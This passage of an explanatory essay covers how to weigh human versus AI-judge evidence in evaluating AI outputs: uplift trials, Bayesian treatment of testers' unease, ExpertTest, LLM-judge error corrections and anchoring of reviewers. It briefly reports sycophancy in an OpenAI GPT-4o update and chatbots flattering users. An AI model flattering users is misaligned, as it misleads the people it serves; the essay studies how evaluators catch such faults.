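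Becker and colleagues consider these figures very weak evidence and think the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Because so many tasks where AI seemed likely to help are missing, the results can't show whether programmers still overestimate the benefit.

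More recent tools are better. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published in November 2026, participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the total benefit of either model.

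Self-reports remain hard to interpret. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Both could be accurate, since people may use AI to quickly do work they would otherwise have skipped. METR examined seven respondents who answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

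METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that its staff adjusted their estimates because they knew about the first trial, though they may have adjusted too far.

A programmer may also be right about their own work but unaware of the problems it causes for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. The data are not experimental, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. But the people who review the code and deal with the incidents may be better placed to notice such problems than the programmer who felt faster.

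### How much a vague report should change our minds

A person's sense that something is odd is harder to use than a reported fault, because there may be nothing definite to check. We can weigh that sense with Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that 5% of a company's model updates have a serious fault that its automated tests miss. Before each release, a panel of testers talks to the model. The panel is uneasy about 50% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones, so unease is five times as likely when there is a fault. If F means that the update is faulty and U means that the panel is uneasy, then

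P(F | U) = P(U | F) P(F) / [P(U | F) P(F) + P(U | not F) P(not F)]

= (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

The chance of a serious fault has risen from 5% to about 21%. The same calculation for 1,000 updates looks like this:

| | Panel uneasy | Panel not uneasy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Sound updates | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

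The panel's unease is a false alarm for 95 of the 120 updates that cause it, and half of the faulty updates cause no unease. The absence of unease is still mildly reassuring, since only 25 of the other 880 updates are faulty (about 3%).

Now suppose that an A/B test comes back favourable. This should reassure the company only if faulty updates get favourable results less often than sound ones. If users enjoy the fault, as they may with flattery, the test might be favourable for 80% of updates, whether they are faulty or not. Of the 120 updates that worried the panel, 20 faulty and 76 sound ones would then pass, so 21% of the updates that passed would be faulty, the same share as before the test. The company would learn nothing about this fault from the good result, however many users took part.

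The same test could be very informative about a fault that users dislike. If the fault made the model slow and forgetful, perhaps only 20% of faulty updates would do well in the A/B test, compared with 80% of sound ones. A favourable result would then lower the chance of a fault from 21% to about 6%. So it would be a mistake to rank either testers or A/B tests above the other in general.

OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Users' positive reactions should not have cancelled out the testers' unease if those reactions were about as likely with a sycophantic model as with a sound one. A company could learn how much weight to give such unease by recording testers' impressions before every launch and comparing them with what happened later.

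### From a probability to a launch decision

A 21% chance of a serious fault means that the update is still probably fine. Whether to delay it depends on the costs. Let p be the chance of a fault, H the harm from releasing a faulty update and D the cost of a delay long enough to find and fix the fault. Delaying is worthwhile if

p × H > D

At 5%, the harm has to be more than 20 times the loss from the delay, but at 21% it has to be only about five times that loss. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, a few days' delay could easily meet that condition, while abandoning months of work might not.

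The company can also use the delay to test for the fault it suspects. Suppose the test detects 80% of faulty updates and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Of the 120 updates that worried the panel, it would flag 20 faulty ones and about 10 sound ones. An update that fails both checks has about a 68% chance of being faulty. One that worries the panel but passes the test has about a 6% chance, close to what it was before either check. The company would delay all 120 updates briefly and only about 30 of them for longer.

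This assumes that somebody chooses the right test, which is difficult when testers can say only that a model feels off. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it might well have thought to test for it if it had paused to ask what was bothering its testers.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. With our invented figures, the panel would be uneasy about 12% of updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that pace the panel would hold up fewer than one a year. That seems acceptable in exchange for catching half of the serious faults that the tests miss, provided that unease leads to an investigation rather than automatic cancellation. A team that releases small changes every day would face a false alarm about every ten days and might soon start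 to ignore the alarms.

### Loud, change-averse and unrepresentative users

Some people dislike any change, and some complain far more than others, so a company that gives weight to unease may make its product worse for everyone else. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code shows how hard this can be. It lowered the effort setting partly in response to complaints about slowness, and the change then led to complaints about quality.

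If the change-averse tester is uneasy about 90% of updates, faulty or not, then by Bayes' rule their unease about this one is no evidence of a fault. Fifty posts by the loudest user are still one person's reaction, and the people who noticed nothing also count.

Suppose three testers work without hearing each other's views, and the panel's figures apply to each of them separately. Each tester is then uneasy about 50% of faulty updates and 10% of sound ones.

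| Uneasy testers out of three | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One | 7.5% |
| Two | 42% |
| Three | 87% |

If only one of the three testers is uneasy, the chance of a fault barely changes, but if all three are, a fault is very likely. This depends on their reactions being independent. If the second and third testers are uneasy only because the first told them about a problem, their reports add no evidence and the chance stays at 21%. The same is true if all three share a taste, such as a dislike of informal language, that makes them uneasy about exactly the same harmless updates. Keeping the testers apart would not help in that case, but choosing testers with different tastes might.

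Complaints from the public are harder to weigh, because the company can't tell whether silent users are content or just didn't bother to write. Anthropic warns that people who rate conversations with Claude may not be typical users, and that their ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for a survey responded. Unrepresentative samples don't always lean towards complaint. In METR's second trial, the missing programmers were often those who expected the most from AI.

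Repeated independent reports can establish that a fault exists without showing how common it is. Suppose 200 people separately report that a chatbot has started to forget what they told it. If 5% of affected users complain, about 4,000 people have the problem, but if only 0.1% complain, about 200,000 do. The company should probably start looking for a bug in either case. Before it changes the product for everyone, though, it needs to ask a random sample of all users whether they have the problem.

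Even a random sample may miss a fault that people enjoy or can't recognise. The participants who preferred flattering advice were not a vocal minority, and asking more people like them whether they liked the advice would only have measured the same preference more precisely. Cheng and colleagues found the problem by also asking participants whether they would apologise and reading what they wrote to the other person.

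## Which cases should be sent to people?

Paying a person to review a case is only worthwhile if they might know something that the AI judge doesn't. A person can have useful information even if they are less accurate than an algorithm overall, so comparing their accuracy is not a sufficient check.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome that depends on two facts and some noise:

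Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm has only X as input but uses it precisely. The person sees both X and U but notices only whether each is above or below average. The person's predictions may well be less accurate because they use X crudely, but they also reflect U, which no algorithm can infer from X. A company that compared only accuracy would drop the person and lose that information.

### Testing whether people add information

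Alur and colleagues devised a test called ExpertTest. Its null hypothesis is that the person adds nothing:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the person's prediction of it, and X is everything the algorithm receives. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so under this hypothesis the person's prediction tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know X. The test works as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases that look the same, or nearly the same, to the algorithm.
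2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the person's two predictions.
3. Count the errors in the resulting set of predictions, or use another measure of loss.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and calculate how often the shuffled predictions do better than the real ones, counting half of any ties.

If the person knows nothing beyond X, shuffling their predictions should improve accuracy about as often as it reduces it. If the real predictions are more accurate than almost every shuffled set, the person probably knows something beyond X.

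Suppose 80 customers ask a shop's chatbot the same question about refunds and get the same answer. An AI judge sees only the question and the answer, so X is identical for all 80. We ask an employee to predict which customers will have to contact the shop again, then wait a week to see which ones do. She can see which branch each customer uses, and she knows from experience that one branch tends to lose paperwork.

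We put the customers into 40 pairs. In 28 of them, swapping her predictions would not change the number of errors, because she predicted the same thing for both customers or because both had the same outcome. In ten pairs she correctly picked the one customer who came back, so a swap would add two errors. In the last two pairs she picked the wrong customer, so a swap would remove two errors.

If she were guessing, each of those 12 pairs would be a coin toss, and she would have a 0.3% chance of getting more than ten right and a 1.6% chance of getting exactly ten right. Adding half of the second figure to the first gives a p-value of about 1.1%, which is fairly strong evidence that she knows something the judge was not told.

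### Doctors and a risk score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute bleeding in the gut, whose doctors had to decide whether to admit them. Guidelines recommend a risk score, calculated from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, to help identify patients who can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return to hospital within 30 days.

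| Who decided | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors seem to have had information that the score lacked, although a hospital looking at this table might reasonably prefer a cut-off of 1 or 2 to their judgment. The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in only two (p < 0.001). For example, a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

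In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have made no difference. The test can give strong evidence that people know something extra without showing that they often do, or that this knowledge is worth the cost of their time.

The test can also mislead when the person's decision affects the outcome. If admission led to more treatment, the doctors' decisions would look better than they were. This is less concerning here because a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers and warns that the test alone cannot establish expertise when the advice may change how students do.

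The test is harder to apply to an AI judge because the judge may read thousands of words, and two cases are rarely alike. We could instead pair cases that the judge gave the same score. A positive result would then show that people add information to the score, but they might have read the same text more skilfully rather than used evidence the judge lacked. Running the judge with and without the missing record, as in the experiments with source documents, can help separate these explanations.

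### Cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart

A follow-up by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replaces identical pairs with larger groups of cases. A group S counts as indistinguishable if, for every model f in some chosen class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. In other words, none of the models' predictions has more than a weak linear relationship with the outcome within the group. If a person's predictions do vary with the outcome there, the person is adding something. The method then learns, separately for each group, how much weight to give the person's opinion. In groups where that opinion has no linear relationship with the outcome, the weight is zero.

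The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms that had done well in a public competition. The task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But for 148 of the patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms marked the condition as present, so they could not separate the sick from the healthy among them.

The reported rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the healthy patients but missed 17 of the sick ones. The radiologist and the algorithms were almost equally accurate, with 107 correct answers for the radiologist and 106 for each algorithm. The radiologist still provided information where the algorithms provided none, although a hospital that cared mainly about missed cases might not want to act on that information alone.

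The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so the difference here was in how well they read the evidence. Five other radiologists set the correct answers by majority vote, which may favour people with the same training.

In a second experiment, people and algorithms predicted whether a team had solved an escape-room puzzle. The people saw photographs of the team, while the algorithms received 33 features extracted from the photographs, such as the number of people and their ages. The best group of people was right 67.3% of the time, and a trained algorithm was right 72.2% of the time. But among teams that the algorithm rated about the same, people's predictions still helped distinguish those that had solved the puzzle from those that hadn't.

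The X-ray result suggests that reviewers shouldn't skip a case just because several models agree on it, because the unanimous cases were the ones where the radiologists had something to add.

### Estimating how many faults a judge misses

If we know how often a judge errs in each direction, we can correct its count of faults. Let π be the true share of faulty outputs, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of faulty outputs it flags) and t its specificity (the share of sound outputs it passes). The share of outputs it flags is then

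p = sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect screening tests:

π = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a judge catches 20% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It flags 20 faulty outputs and 9 sound ones, which together make up 2.9% of the total. The correction gives (0.029 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true rate. But the correction doesn't identify the 80 faulty outputs that the judge passed, so somebody still has to look for them.

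*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. With those figures, the correction lowers a raw rate of 6% to about 3%, but it did not change the study's main conclusions.

The correction fails when the judge reports no faults. If p = 0, the numerator is t − 1, which is zero or negative, so the formula can never reveal a fault. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the coffee-ordering agent, whose release gate missed every fault in one batch. A gate that passes everything has sensitivity 0 and specificity 1, so the formula becomes 0/0.

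A judge that flags few outputs can make the estimated share of faulty outputs unreliable, even after correcting for the judge's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when s + t − 1 is small, where s is the share of faulty outputs the judge flags and t is the share of sound outputs it passes. If a judge flags 12% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, s + t − 1 is 0.02. The correction divides by this number, so an error of one percentage point in p, the share of all outputs flagged, moves the estimate by 50 points.

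The sensitivity and specificity also have to be estimated, usually from a sample that people have labelled. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the mix of labelled cases as results come in, to make the final estimate more precise.

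### How many human labels can a judge save?

Another correction adds the average difference between people and the judge to the judge's own average:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the reviewed outputs

If a judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs, and people's pass rate in a random sample of them is 8 percentage points lower than the judge's, the estimated pass rate is 82%. This version still works when the judge passes everything, but the judge's score then cancels out. The estimate is then people's pass rate in the sample, so using the judge saves no work.

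Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labelling a judge can save in general. Suppose we would need n\* human labels to reach some level of precision without a judge. With unlimited AI judgments and randomly chosen human reviews, we still need at least

n = n\*(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail scores and the true ones. Their main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model gets its task right (provided that the judge is right at least half of the time). In that situation, a judge can save at most half of the labels.

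The earlier example shows why. A system gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a judge is 90% accurate. If their errors are unrelated, the judge flags 90 wrong answers but also 90 right ones, so half of its flags are false. ρ² is then 0.39, and the judge saves at most 39% of the labels. If 80 of the judge's 100 errors instead fall on the system's wrong answers, ρ² drops to about 0.07, and the judge saves at most about 7% of the labels, though it is still 90% accurate.

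Dorner and colleagues mostly found savings of less than half in experiments on two benchmarks, except when strong models judged much weaker ones. The limit also applies to poorly instructed crowdworkers, who can be less accurate than the model they are grading. It doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, as it may be when a judge can look up the right answer.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a later paper, supports the same conclusion. It reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 chatbot comparisons. If the model's errors were evenly balanced between the two sides, ρ² would be about 0.13, for a saving of 13%. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the model and people will agree, and using its predictions to filter the AI labels.

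Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to plan a study with the same mathematics. If ρ² is 0.7, we can match the precision of 200 human ratings with about 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ones, but we need at least 60 human ratings however many AI ratings we add. A ρ² of 0.7 would be optimistic for a judge assessing a model as capable as itself.

Kim also recommends sending more cases to people where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. In one example with two equally large groups of cases, ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the plan that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. But compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, such plans saved at most 12.9% of human ratings in Kim's examples, and barely 2% when the groups were more alike.

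These savings are for estimating an average. Choosing cases carefully matters much more when the aim is to find individual faults.

### Sending people the cases where the judge is unsure

The usual rule is to accept a judge's verdict when it is confident and escalate the case when it is not. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give this rule a statistical guarantee. A user chooses an acceptable rate of disagreement, α, and the method finds a confidence threshold λ such that

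P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

People first label a calibration set, usually of about 500 cases, which is used to find the threshold. The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it, stopping before the upper bound on the disagreement rate exceeds α. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, which was 90% in the experiments.

A small, cheap model judges each case first. If its confidence is too low, a stronger model judges the case, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. On chatbot comparisons with a target of 85% agreement with people, the system gave a verdict in 63.2% of cases and met its target in 91% of 1,000 runs. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. The models are old, but the guarantee on agreement doesn't depend on which models are used.

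Jung and colleagues also had to improve the judges' confidence scores. On one dataset, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its rate of agreement was about 22 percentage points. They reduced the gap to under 10 points by showing the model examples of several annotators' choices, having it imitate each annotator, and using the level of agreement among the imitations as the confidence score.

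The cases that the system declined to judge were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators backed the majority choice in those cases, compared with 90.2% in the others. The system's abstentions were therefore a reasonable sign that a case was debatable. However, a single reviewer's opinion is least conclusive in debatable cases.

Escalation can produce a lot of work. At the same rate, the system would leave 3,680 of 10,000 outputs without a verdict, and a team that could review only 500 would still have to choose among them. Dorner and colleagues add that leaving out such cases can distort a comparison between models if the cases are more common among one model's answers than another's.

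*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a useful step by having an uncertain judge search the web before it abstains. The search could recover some of the evidence the judge was not given before a person has to review the case. Cases that are still uncertain are marked for human review, though the study did not carry out those reviews.

### When the judge is confident and wrong

A judge's confidence depends on the information it receives. If faulty and sound outputs look the same to it, it will be equally confident about both, so escalating the doubtful cases won't help to find the faulty ones. Missing context often leaves no sign that would lower its confidence. The summary of the manager's "quite good" looks like an easy case unless something prompts the judge to check where she comes from.

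Even when judges have the evidence, they make many of their errors confidently. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge JEV made 21% of its errors on one benchmark, and 12% on another, with a confidence of at least 0.9. A rule that accepted verdicts at that level of confidence would have let all of those errors through. GPT-4.1 mini made only 3% of its errors on the second benchmark that confidently, but it was so rarely confident that the same rule would have sent more than 90% of its cases to people.

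A guarantee of agreement doesn't solve the problem either. If 100 of 10,000 outputs contain faults that the judge can't detect, it could miss all of them and still meet a target of 95% agreement. If the people who labelled the calibration set saw only what the judge saw, they probably lacked the same evidence. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) offers similar guarantees and warns that they do not certify that a verdict is correct.

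Asking more AI judges may add little. The median verdict of three judges repeated 82 of the 84 confident errors in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) relates this to a standard formula for correlated samples. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent judges. With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

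### Dividing up 500 reviews

Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs and can pay for 500 human reviews. Of these outputs, 1,000 depend on context that the user did not state, and 100 of those contain a hidden fault. The judge confidently passes all 1,000. Assume for now that a reviewer always recognises a fault.

| How the company uses its 500 reviews | Hidden faults found, on average |
|---|---|
| The 500 cases where the judge is least confident | 0 |
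| A random draw from all 10,000 | 5 |
| 450 from the unstated-context cases, 50 from the other 9,000 | 45 |
| All 500 from the unstated-context cases | 50 |

Reviewing a random 5% of the outputs finds about 5% of the faults. Reviewing half of the unstated-context cases costs the same and finds about half of the faults, ten times as many. Reviewing the least confident cases finds none of these faults, though it may well find others.

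The company has to recognise the cases that depend on unstated context without knowing which ones are faulty. It might look for requests for personal advice, or questions whose answers depend on the country. An imperfect filter can still help a lot. If it selects 1,000 outputs that contain only 50 of the 100 faults, reviewing 500 of those outputs will find about 25 faults.

### The value of a review

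A company has to compare many kinds of case. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after learning more. A review is worth paying for if this value exceeds the review's cost.

For an output that the judge would otherwise pass, the rule becomes

q × r × H > c

Here q is the chance that the output is faulty, r is the chance that the reviewer recognises the fault, H is the harm that fixing the fault prevents, and c is the cost of the review. The formula ignores false alarms and the cost of the fix. The figures below are invented, and each review costs $4.

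| Kind of case | q | r | H | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is unsure, but it is a matter of taste | 40% | 50% | $5 | $1.00 |
| The judge is confident, but the context is unstated | 10% | 80% | $200 | $16.00 |
| The judge is confident, and the case is routine | 0.1% | 80% | $200 | $0.16 |

Only the unstated-context cases are worth reviewing here, even though the judge is much more likely to be wrong about matters of taste. If the company can't afford every worthwhile review, it should start with those that offer the most value per dollar.

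A review has no value if its result can't change what anyone does, as with the notes that the coffee-ordering agent's gate never read.

Finding one fault can also be worth more than the formula suggests, because it may lead to a repair that prevents many similar faults. If 10% of a group is faulty, reviewing 20 cases gives an 88% chance of finding at least one fault. It therefore makes sense to review in small batches, look for a common cause after each batch, and then decide which cases to review next.

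### Why some reviews should stay random

The rule needs an estimate of q for each kind of case. If nobody has thought of a certain kind of fault, the company will treat q as close to zero, never review those cases, and never discover its mistake.

This is why it's worth keeping the 50 random reviews in the table, even though the company finds about five fewer of the faults it knows how to look for as a result. Suppose another fault that nobody suspects affects 2% of the other 9,000 outputs. That is 180 faults, more than the company was originally looking for. Fifty random reviews have a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and 250 random reviews over five batches have a 99% chance. If the company always used all its reviews on the unstated-context cases, it would never find any of them.

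If 50 random reviews find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 6%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no faults about 5% of the time. Random reviews must also include outputs that the judge passed with high confidence, or they cannot reveal the faults it missed in them.

Researchers have looked for quicker ways to find these "unknown unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) describes a method that divides the cases into groups, has people label some from each, and uses the labels to learn where confident errors are most common. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) describes a method that gives a higher score for finding errors unlike those already found, so that the search doesn't concentrate on similar cases. It also describes an earlier game called "Beat the Machine", in which people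 compete to find cases that a classifier gets wrong.

The first two methods work only if cases with similar faults have something visible in common. People playing a game can also use what they know about the world, so they may think of a type of case that isn't in the company's data.

### Learning where human labels help most

Developers face a similar choice when they collect preferences for training. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2025) had people label selected comparisons and an AI label the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Who Should We Listen to More?* and also consider whose preferences the human labels represent.

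Their method starts with one model's prediction of which of two answers a particular person will prefer, and estimates how wrong it is by consulting three other models. If p is the first model's probability that the person prefers answer A, and m is the average probability from the other three, the estimated error is

s = m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

If all the models put the probability at 95%, s is about 0.05. If the first model says 95% and the others average 50%, s is about 0.45, so a human label looks roughly ten times as useful.

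The method then gives more weight to people whose preferences the AI labels represent badly, and to any group the developer has chosen to prioritise. Ding and colleagues score from 0 to 1 how well the AI labels represent each person. With the settings in their main test, an improvement for someone at 0.6 counts about four times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9. After each choice, the method updates that person's score and looks for the most valuable label to choose next.

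With true labels for 20% of comparisons, this approach closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on true ones. This is impressive, but the training experiments used fictional profiles with synthetic preferences. The method also uses models to identify where a model is wrong, so it will give low priority to a preference that all four models confidently get wrong. To catch such errors, a learned router of this kind still needs labels for some randomly chosen comparisons.

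The type of label matters too. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget between asking people for the correct answer and asking which of two AI answers they prefer. A preference may be quicker to give, but both answers could be wrong.

### Which person to ask

So far we have assumed that a reviewer recognises either every fault or 80% of them, but in practice this share, r, depends on the reviewer. Suppose a company has $1,000 to spend on reviewing the unstated-context cases, of which 10% are faulty. Reviewers who don't know the context charge $2 per review and recognise 10% of the faults, so 500 reviews find five. People who know the context charge $10 and recognise 90%, so 100 reviews find nine, which makes them the better choice here.

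Users know what they were trying to do, so the man who asked for help with his New Year message is the best person to ask whether the draft says what he meant. Asking him one question may take almost no effort. But he is a poor judge of whether the chatbot flattered him, and he may not notice a technical error.

A domain expert is the right person to judge a case when recognising the fault takes specialist knowledge or familiarity with an unwritten professional standard. A doctor can recognise dangerous advice that a patient found reassuring, and a project's maintainer can tell that a piece of code doesn't belong. But experts don't reliably know what a particular user wanted, as the comparison of AI-built websites showed.

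Experts are also hard to get. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark that used experts to evaluate AI answers to executives' decision tasks, warns that a different group of experts would produce different numbers. Adding newer models also becomes harder over time, because the organisation loses access to the original experts. It therefore seems wasteful to use experts on cases that an ordinary user could settle.

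Some faults harm people who never used the system. The man's mother did not ask for an AI-written message, but it might hurt her. If the company can't ask her, it could ask other people of her age and background, who may recognise that serious news should come by telephone. One such person can't speak for the whole group, though.

Strangers lack this context, which can help when the question is whether a newcomer will understand something. Someone who has never used an app can show where it is confusing, while its designers may no longer be able to see the problem. Strangers also suit many of the random reviews, since they cost little and can report anything that seems odd. But they will miss most faults that depend on local knowledge, so some random cases should also go to users and experts.

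When it isn't clear whom to ask, a company can run ExpertTest separately on users, experts and strangers. Each group would predict the outcomes of the same pairs of cases, where the two cases in a pair look identical to the judge, and the company would wait to see what happened. If only the users' predictions are more accurate than the same predictions shuffled, there is little reason to pay experts to review that kind of case.

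## How can evaluations be designed to gather this evidence?

Even after a company finds the right person to ask, it can fail to learn or use what that person knows. It may suggest an answer before they have given their own, or store their reply where the people who decide on a launch never look.

It is better to ask people open questions before showing them a rubric. Suppose a company asks the man who wrote to his mother to score the chatbot's draft from 1 to 5 for politeness and clarity. He gives it high scores, but the form has no space to say that his family shares serious news by telephone. He might have mentioned this if the first question had been "What would you change about this, and why?" The rubric is still useful afterwards, since open answers are hard to count or compare.

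Open answers can also improve the rubric. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay by Laura Dietz, describes a 2024 study in which Shankar and colleagues observed what they called criteria drift. People refined their criteria as they graded, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they saw. A team that finalises its rubric before anyone has read an output will miss those criteria.

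### Human verdicts before AI verdicts

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much an AI's suggestions change people's answers. They hired 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some participants worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a model.

When people couldn't see GPT-4's labels, a majority of the five chose only 40% of them. When people could see the labels, a majority chose 81–87%, depending on how the researchers presented them. Telling people that the labels came from AI made little difference.

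A developer who tested GPT-4 against these labels would get an inflated score. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases. The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per excerpt alone and 66–79 seconds with GPT-4's help, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about the suggestions.

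These labels were matters of interpretation, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) used cases with a clear right answer. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three crimes and rated each defendant's chance of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw verdicts from a supposed AI system, which the researchers had scripted to be wrong in the last case.

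| | Judged before seeing the AI's verdict | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

If the aim is to find out what the AI gets wrong, people need to judge before they see its verdict. The company should also keep that first judgment on record, because people may abandon a correct judgment after seeing a wrong verdict. When people who had judged first were shown the AI's wrong verdict and could respond to it, their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. Showing the verdict first may help when the AI is usually right and the aim is to make a good decision today.

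Only 25 of the 150 participants in this experiment endorsed the AI's wrong verdict, so Dietz's essay overstates the result when it cites the experiment as evidence that people usually agree blindly with a wrong judge. Another 67 settled on "medium", so the AI more often made people less sure of what they had read. The AI's verdict had a similar effect in a second experiment with 260 people and clearer testimony. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's verdict rated the chance of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not.

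### The trap of correcting an AI's draft

Many companies have a person check the AI judge's verdicts and correct any that seem wrong. They may then give the corrections to the judge as examples. Any error the person misses then counts as a human-approved verdict. Dietz (2026) warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that errors can compound when developers train or calibrate a judge on such labels.

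In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments in which researchers had planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, if 100 of a judge's 1,000 assessments were wrong, experts would object to 44 of the wrong ones and 90 of the correct ones, and the other 56 errors would pass expert review. The experts also caught a smaller share of false negatives (40%) than false positives (51%), which suggests that it is harder to notice what a judge has left out.

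A shared draft can also hide disagreement. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a test in which four people rated a conference paper with the help of the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. We can infer little from four ratings, but anyone who saw only the later set would not know that one original reviewer had thought the paper poor and another very good.

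A safer procedure is to have people and the AI judge assess the same cases separately, lock both sets of verdicts, and then compare them, which can reveal mistakes on either side. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw a model's answers only after giving their own, and those answers revealed several things they had overlooked. For example, the annotators had not labelled the comment "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as being about vegetarian food.

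The judge also should not see people's verdicts before giving its own. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and Mercep (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that earlier scores shifted the ratings of seven of eight AI judges. In a classification task, a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of corrections and flipped about 10% of correct judgments. Warning the judges to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the overall effect.

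Dietz points out that grading without help is slow and tedious, and that two people may interpret a complex rubric differently. She proposes that experts choose the required facts and AI match them to the answers. This should work well for facts such as the warning signs that a medical answer must mention. It is less useful for judging how a message feels to its reader, because the son could not have listed in advance everything that might make a message sound cold to his mother.

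### What people miss while looking for something else

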